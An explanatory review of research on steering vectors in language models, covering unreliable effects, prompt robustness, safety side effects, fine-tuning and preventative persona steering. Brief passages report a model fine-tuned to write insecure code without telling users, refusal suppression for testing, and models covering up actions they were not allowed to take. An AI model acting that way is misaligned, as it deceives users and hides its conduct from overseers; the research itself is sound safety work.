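Joschka Braun studied reversed effects in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and in a shorter paper with colleagues, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both apply contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and test it on the 36 datasets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behaviour, and measured how steering changed the difference. If the difference falls from 2 to 1.5, steering has had the opposite of its intended effect, even though the model still picks the same answer.

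Steering made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, which added an instruction, five worked examples, the answer, or some combination of these. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet no format was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others.

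Two properties of the training activations did predict which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is how well the pairs agree in direction. When the differences between positive and negative activations point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average and leave a short steering vector. Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is 1 if every pair points the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, then

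average cosine between a difference and v = 1 / ratio

so these ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, or angles of 60 degrees and more than 75. Even for the easiest behaviours, a typical pair therefore points well away from the vector that represents it.

The other property is the discriminability index d′, which Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. For easily steered behaviours, the positive and negative activations form two separate groups along v, while for behaviours that are harder to steer, the groups overlap. Braun trained linear classifiers that separated the groups completely even for the harder behaviours. But a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, so this doesn't show that those behaviours have a clean direction other than v.

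Directional agreement is a useful warning sign, but a developer can raise it without improving steering. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the pairs agreed so closely that ten gave almost the same vector as 500, but steering was no more reliable. Agreement probably rose because every pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, which pushed all the differences in a common direction. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format than for choosing a format.

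Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction. The lengths of the differences varied about equally for easy and hard behaviours, which suggests that the problem is the direction, not the strength. Hsu and colleagues' results complicate this, because they kept their directions fixed and improved steering a great deal by varying only the strength. But their strengths could change sign from token to token, and they steered after every layer, which allows far more varied edits than one vector at layer 13. Braun's findings are correlations from a single model and layer, so poor agreement may be a symptom of whatever makes a behaviour hard to steer.

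### The same vector with a different prompt

A vector that passes its tests may still fail when users write prompts in another form. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) use separate calibration questions to choose one strength for each method, then change the prompts without adjusting that strength. They test four methods, including contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, on six models and eight behaviours. To pass, a method must make the target answer reliably more likely, preserve accuracy on general benchmarks, and keep its effect when the prompts change.

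The table shows the average probability of the target answer with contrastive activation addition. The prompt changes add a role description, rewrite the template, or convert the text to Base64, which encodes it as seemingly random characters.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Steering | Steering, role added | Steering, new template | Steering, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
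| Hallucination, Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Adding a role lowered the scores for hallucination but raised them for refusal, so a developer can't assume that a change of wording will weaken or strengthen steering. The choice of method mattered even when the wording stayed the same. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering with a principal component lowered the probability of the target answer for hallucination from 0.59 to 0.36, although it was meant to raise it.

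Ding and colleagues treat the drop in scores with Base64 as evidence that steering is brittle. But the scores all fall to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing between two answers, and models this small may be unable to read Base64. If so, a fine-tuned or prompted model would fail too.

Their robustness score has a related weakness. It divides the steered model's score on the changed prompts by its score on the original ones, so a method that worked well on the original prompts can lose a larger share of its score. For refusal with Base64, Llama-2-7B-Chat drops from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66% of its score, while Gemma-7B drops from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83%. Of the eight combinations of model and method, only Gemma-7B with contrastive activation addition passed the robustness test for refusal, even though steering had raised its score only to 0.58. A better measure would compare the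 steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts.

None of the eight combinations passed the first test, which requires a high score, an improvement over the unsteered model and consistency across questions. Contrastive activation addition passed the test of general abilities on all four models. Inference-time intervention failed it on all four, even though it had often been at least as good at producing the target answer.

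### Which behaviours move together

General benchmarks miss many side effects, because a model can keep its knowledge and reasoning while its manner or its judgement changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measure nine aspects of a model's behaviour with 18 datasets:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
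- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts a text the model has just read
- extrinsic hallucination, which invents facts
- social behaviour, including flattery, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtly altering a user's opinion when rewording it
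- normative judgement, which covers moral dilemmas and political views

They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each of the first five aspects and then measured all nine.

The five steering methods differ in how they find a direction and what they do with it. DIM removes the component of the activations along the difference in means at every layer. ACE uses the same direction at one layer, but sets that component to its average on the negative examples instead of zero. Contrastive activation addition adds a difference in means at the tokens after the user's instruction. The PCA method adds the first principal component at every token. LAT also adds principal components, but computes them from differences between randomly paired activations and applies them at several layers.

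To summarise the side effects, Siu and colleagues use a measure they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the other datasets)

If steering changes one of nine other scores by 0.3 and leaves the rest unchanged, entanglement is √(0.09/9), or 0.1. Squaring gives large changes more weight. It also counts improvements as entanglement, so the measure shows how much the model's other behaviour changed, not whether it got worse.

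Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, whichever aspect the researchers steered. The changes exceeded 10% on Llama and were about 5% on the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case. The largest single deterioration in social behaviour was 76%. Many steering studies check for side effects using only mathematics or general knowledge, where this experiment found the smallest side effects.

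Steering against hallucination could also move a model's political views, by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right. Targeting intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right. On Qwen, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias. Suppressing refusals to test the models' robustness consistently increased flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation. The effect of this suppression on moral judgement ranged from severe on Llama to negligible on Qwen. Steering for a harmless trait can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so developers should repeat their safety tests after adding any steering vector.

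Two steering vectors with the same purpose can have different side effects. On Llama, both contrastive activation addition and PCA substantially reduced extrinsic hallucination. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but contrastive activation addition increased it. A general list of behaviours that usually change together would therefore be of limited use, and developers have to test each vector on the model they want to steer.

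Overlap between the directions for different concepts may explain some of these side effects. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which would make some overlap unavoidable, but they did not test this.

### Strength and the quality of the text

Multiple-choice tests can't show how steering affects long pieces of writing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity using difference-in-means vectors, each computed from 100 pairs of texts, at strengths from −5 to 5.

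Steering controlled everything except toxicity well, but quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. (In SteerScope, too, side effects generally grew with the intended effect.) As strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events missing from the article when the vector was for positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, presumably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what happened but often can't make bad news cheerful.

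The first stage is more dangerous in practice because a reader has to check the original article to notice an invented event, whereas repetition is obvious from the summary alone. Perplexity is also unlikely to reveal an invented event.

Toxicity responded differently to steering because the models' developers had trained them to avoid it. Llama 8B produced hardly any toxic text until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the summaries were mostly repeated toxic words. Quality had already begun to drop at strengths above 1. Larger models withstood strong steering better than small ones for all four properties.

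Braun and colleagues also compared steering with prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. For Llama 1B on news articles, the average scores were:

| Property | Steering, −2 | Steering, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, 1 | Steering, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
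| Complexity of language | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At a strength of 1, steering had about the same effect as a prompt. At 2 it changed topic and sentiment much more, but that is close to where quality collapses. The last row shows quality starting to decline. Positive strengths there should make the language simpler, but doubling the strength made the average summary slightly more complex and raised the standard deviation from 2.8 to 5.7. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It also benefited more from model size, and the two methods were about equally strong on larger models.

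Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. On Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to 0.5, while steering with an encouraging prompt needed only 0.5. At the same strength, the combination lowered quality more than steering alone did, especially above 1, so a developer who adds a prompt without reducing the steering strength may get worse text than before. Braun and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned models, and they relied on automatic measures that may miss subtle fabrications.

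### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning has the same kinds of side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic, less fair or less safe in general. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can increase flattery and political bias and reduce truthfulness, although it is meant to make models behave better.

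One familiar problem is forgetting, where a model loses abilities that the new training data don't exercise. A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let the model's answer to an input x be w·x, with w = (1, 0). For the old input (1, 0) the answer is 1, which is correct. For the new input (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6, but the correct answer is 1.6. A training step on the new input adds a multiple of that input to the weights. Adding it once gives

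w = (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

which answers the new input correctly, since 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. But the answer to the old input has also risen to 1.6. The unwanted change is the dot product of the two inputs, just as the side effect of a steering vector on another concept depends on the dot product of their directions.

Fine-tuning has a remedy that a fixed vector lacks, which is to train on both inputs together. This leads to w = (1, 1.25), which answers both correctly. Developers can therefore protect an ability by mixing examples of it into the training data, if they know it needs protecting.

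Sun and colleagues' experiments and SteerScope both used small, narrow training sets without that precaution, so their losses from full fine-tuning probably overstate the damage from training on a developer's usual mixture of data.

Narrow training can also cause misbehaviour well outside its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. Similarly, Herbster and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its MASK score by about seven points, although MASK doesn't test financial advice.

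Good behaviour may not spread as readily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of a researcher at a company that trains such models, not the result of a controlled comparison. Lindsey's team now puts more of its effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including models' attempts to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

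Training can spread bad behaviour to new situations and still fail to spread good behaviour. This is because it rewards any change that fits the examples, and the examples rarely determine what the model should do elsewhere. A model can learn to write insecure code by becoming more malicious in general. It can also learn to give honest answers in training by recognising the kinds of question used there, without becoming more honest on other questions.

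We can't yet say whether steering or fine-tuning has worse side effects on safety. Siu and colleagues tested only steering, and the fine-tuning studies they cite used other models and measures. Researchers could compare the two methods directly by fine-tuning models for the same five goals and then testing them on Siu and colleagues' 18 datasets.

### Steering only when it is needed

Many side effects arise because a fixed vector acts on every request, including those that need no correction. Conditional steering adds the vector only when a test indicates it is needed. JAM and the method from Herbster and colleagues both test which side of a boundary an activation falls on.

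Siu and colleagues instead check the user's request. A program computes the cosine between the prompt's activations and a second vector, called the condition vector, which is used to recognise the kind of request. The program applies the steering vector, which changes the answer, only if the cosine exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, it would steer the model for a prompt with a cosine of 0.5 but not for one with a cosine of 0.1.

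They compared conditional steering with two ways of choosing the settings for ordinary steering. Their standard procedure rejects any layer and strength that noticeably changes the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Without this filter, ordinary steering for refusal and hallucination had a stronger intended effect but often more than twice the entanglement. They also ran conditional steering without the filter. For refusal, it kept the stronger effect with about as little entanglement as the standard procedure. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only slightly more entanglement.

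Conditional steering did poorly on bias because the bias prompts were too similar to the everyday instructions the researchers had used to calibrate the condition. As a result, it steered many requests it should have left alone. Even where the condition worked, some side effects remained, because the condition did not make the steering vector itself more precise. The filter on next-token probabilities is worth using in any case, because it requires only a set of ordinary prompts and can be applied without knowing which side effects to expect.

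Braun and colleagues apply a condition to every token of a summary. They place each activation on the line through the averages of the negative and positive examples, scaled so that the negative average is at −1 and the positive average at 1. For an activation h, its position is

κ = 2(h − m)·v / ‖v‖²

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. The program skips any token with κ above 1, because it already has more of the property than the average positive example. In the politeness example, v = (3, −1) and m = (2.5, 1.5). The activation (5, 1) has κ = 1.6, so the program leaves it alone, while (2, 2) has κ = −0.4 and gets the push.

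On Gemma 4B at a strength of 1, this reduced the damage to the text but usually weakened control. For sentiment in chat summaries, quality improved with no measurable loss of control. For readability in summaries of scientific papers, the loss of control was large, at 0.41 on the readability scale. The threshold could have been too low, since an average positive example may still be less simple than the developer wants. Braun and colleagues reported results for only one threshold, and a higher one might have preserved more of the effect.

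Neither kind of condition is designed to fix the reversed effects in Braun's thesis. An activation can be well below the threshold, and therefore be steered, on a question where the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

### Adding the trait during training

A developer who knows which trait fine-tuning might introduce can try to keep the model from learning it. Anthropic proposed this in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how a program finds these vectors from a written description of the trait. The program collects activations with and without the trait, calculates the difference between their means at each layer, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

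Developers can subtract a persona vector while the model writes to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. They can also measure activations along the vector to detect when the model is drifting. Less obviously, they can use preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the flattery direction, and the training answers are so flattering that the model fits them best at 4. Let a be the position that the weights produce on their own, and c the amount that the program adds. Training then minimises

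(a + c − 4)²

and the weights settle at a = 4 − c. With ordinary fine-tuning, c is 0 and the model learns the full 4. With c = 4, the vector supplies all the flattery that the data call for, so the weights have no reason to change in that direction, and the model returns to 0 when the program removes the vector. With c = 2 it keeps half the trait, and with c = 6 it ends up at −2, more critical than it was at the start.

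The calculation assumes that flattery lies along one direction and that nothing else the model learns depends on that direction. If the model comes to rely on the added vector in other ways, removing it could have side effects. In Anthropic's experiments, preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Siu and colleagues' results for social behaviour and normative judgement suggest that a knowledge test may miss the most important changes.

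*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out a more demanding check. It covers flattery and hallucination in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At every steering strength, it measures the trait, the coherence of the text, the MMLU score and how the model handles unsafe requests. The control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without steering (c = 0). Without that control, a developer could mistake the effects of the fine-tuning data, good or bad, for effects of steering.

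Preventative steering also requires the developer to know which traits to prevent. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code can compute a vector for flattery or malice beforehand, but they would have to suspect that the model might learn that trait from the data.
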